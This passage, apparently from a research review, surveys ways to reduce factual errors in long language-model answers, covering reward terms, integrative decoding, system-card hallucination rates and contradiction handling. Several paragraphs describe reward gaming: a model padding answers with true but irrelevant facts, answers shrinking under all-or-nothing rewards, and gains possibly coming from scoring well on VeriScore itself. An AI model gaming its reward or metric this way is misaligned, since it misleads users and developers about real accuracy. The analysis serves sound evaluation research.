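| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
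| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Without the relevance term, the model learned to give true but mostly irrelevant information. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, it correctly replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law that did little to answer the question.

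Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that rewarding precision also shortens answers, yet in their table rewarding precision alone made answers more detailed. The "+ 1" in the formula, which they added to avoid dividing by zero, may be the reason. It gives an answer with a single claim only 0.5 even if that claim is correct, while an answer with thirty claims, all correct, gets 0.97.

Both the training reward and the final evaluation used VeriScore, though with different underlying models, and no people checked the results. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to score higher on VeriScore rather than making fewer unsupported claims.

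### Short answers and how to prevent them

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows answers getting shorter. One of the paper's rewards gives 1 to an answer with no unsupported sentences and 0 to any other, so the model has no incentive to include claims that might be unsupported.

Their alternative adds a checklist of required and optional points for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash draft the checklist, and a third model merges their drafts. Required points make up 80% of the coverage score, and optional points count only once the answer has all the required ones. Suppose the health official's question has two optional points and four required ones, including the timing of the peak and the effect of closing schools. An answer that covers three of the required points scores 0.6, and one that covers all four and one optional point scores 0.9.

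Each cell below gives the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, then coverage, then the number of claims per answer.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4% / 45.9% / 16.0 | 20.6% / 36.4% / 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% / 33.4% / 11.7 | 51.2% / 16.3% / 8.6 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% / 54.6% / 36.0 | 14.9% / 52.8% / 34.5 |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% / 48.0% / 23.0 | 49.9% / 45.7% / 17.3 |
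| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% / 49.9% / 24.9 | 38.2% / 46.1% / 17.8 |

When training rewarded only support, the DeepSeek model's coverage fell by more than half. Adding coverage to the reward restored it and barely reduced support. The same change erased most of Qwen's gain in support, so the trade-off between support and coverage depends on the model.

Wang and colleagues prefer the version with all three terms, partly because it also did better on creative writing. Its weights are 0.5 for support, 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for relevance. Any fully supported answer therefore gets at least 0.5, and an answer with even one unsupported sentence gets at most 0.5. Coverage makes the most difference when none of the model's attempts is fully supported, which is common with models this small.

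None of the rewards helped with biographies written from memory, where the share of fully supported answers stayed near zero. The rewards didn't supply facts the model lacked, though training can teach a model to be careful with what it knows.

An all-or-nothing reward doesn't always shorten answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 if nothing in the answer contradicted the documents retrieved for the question, and 0 otherwise. The share of incorrect claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, and the number of correct claims hardly changed.

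Two differences from the support-only reward probably explain this. The reward penalised only contradicted claims, so the model could keep claims that the documents didn't mention. The training also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and stopped early if scores on other tasks dropped by more than 10%. The drawback is that this reward usually wouldn't penalise an unsupported forecast like C8.

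### Favouring what several samples share

A model can also avoid some errors without training if the program that picks its words takes several earlier answers into account. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, do this in three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times.
2. For each answer, the program builds a new prompt with the question, that answer, and the question again.
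3. The model continues all the prompts at once. At each step the program multiplies the probabilities that the prompts give to each possible next token, and adds the token with the highest product to all of them.

Suppose the model assigns "1,500" a probability of 0.6 under one prompt and 0.1 under another, and assigns "uncertain" 0.3 under both. The products are 0.06 for "1,500" and 0.09 for "uncertain", so the program writes "uncertain". This method tends to leave out details that only one answer contains.

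With Llama 3, accuracy on lists of computer scientists' achievements rose from 26.6% to 42.0%. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, precision rose only from 90.0% to 92.2%, but the answers also contained more correct facts. The gains were much smaller with Llama 2. The method needs access to the model's probabilities. It also keeps any mistake that appears in every answer, as do other methods based on repeated sampling.

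### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. The tests for factual errors change so often that progress is hard to follow from one model to the next.

In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 and older models on LongFact and the FActScore biographies, letting them search the web. GPT-5's thinking version had error rates of 0.7% to 1.0%, compared with 3.1% to 5.7% for o3 and o4-mini. Error rates this low make it hard to compare newer models using these tests.

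OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a harder test, made from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It measures how many replies contain any error and how many repeat the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. The card shows the rates only in a chart, and its description of the test doesn't mention search. The rates would be much higher than in ordinary use because the test consists of cases that earlier models got wrong. GPT-6.2 has since succeeded Astra.

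Whether errors are measured per claim or per response matters as much as the choice of test. According to AIgazine, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 made errors in 0.8% of claims but a major error in 5.8% of responses. The second figure is more relevant to someone who relies on a whole answer.

Anthropic tests its models separately for factual hallucinations and for hallucinations about the user's input. Claude Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card.

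### Scientific questions and contradictions

Most of the training gains are on biographies and general knowledge. The medical terms in the fine-tuning study are an exception, but defining a term seldom requires the kind of reasoning that connects C1, C2 and C3. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where wrong answers fell by 21.7% as the model learned to say "I don't know". Those questions are multiple choice, so the result doesn't show that long scientific answers improved.

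GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance, according to OpenAI's figures in the *Public evidence library*. In OpenAI's results on HealthBench Professional, which grades answers to clinicians' questions, Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 after an adjustment for length. That score depends on how many criteria an answer meets, so it isn't an error rate.

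None of these experiments or developers' tests counts contradictions between the claims in an answer. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), "consistency" means agreement with the knowledge already stored in the model. *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing contradictions within an answer. Its system builds a long text passage by passage, keeps a list of the facts stated so far, and rejects any continuation that conflicts with the list. It then trains a model to prefer the chosen continuations to others picked at random.

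GPT-4o's rating of a Llama model's finished texts rose from 85.1 to 88.3 out of 100. Ping and colleagues measured quality and length but didn't count contradictions, so it's unclear whether the model contradicts itself less. Most of the pairs probably taught it something other than avoiding contradictions, since a continuation picked at random is usually worse for other reasons.

Rewarding a model for support and coverage could even preserve the conflict between C1, C2 and C3, because each may match a published source and a point on the checklist.
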